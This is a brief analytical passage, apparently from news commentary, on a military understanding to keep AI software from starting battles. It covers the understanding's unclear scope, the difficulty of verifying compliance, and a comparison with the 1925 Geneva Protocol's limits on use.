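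The understanding could prevent a disaster if it stops either army from letting software start a battle. Its scope is uncertain, because Bessent spoke at one point of any military decision and at another of major operations. He described no way to verify compliance, which would be hard because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is still involved. The understanding also requires little of either army, because few commanders want a machine to start a war on its own.

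This restraint applies only to how the two armies use AI and leaves them free to make their systems as powerful as they like. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also covered only use, and the first treaty banning possession came 47 years later.
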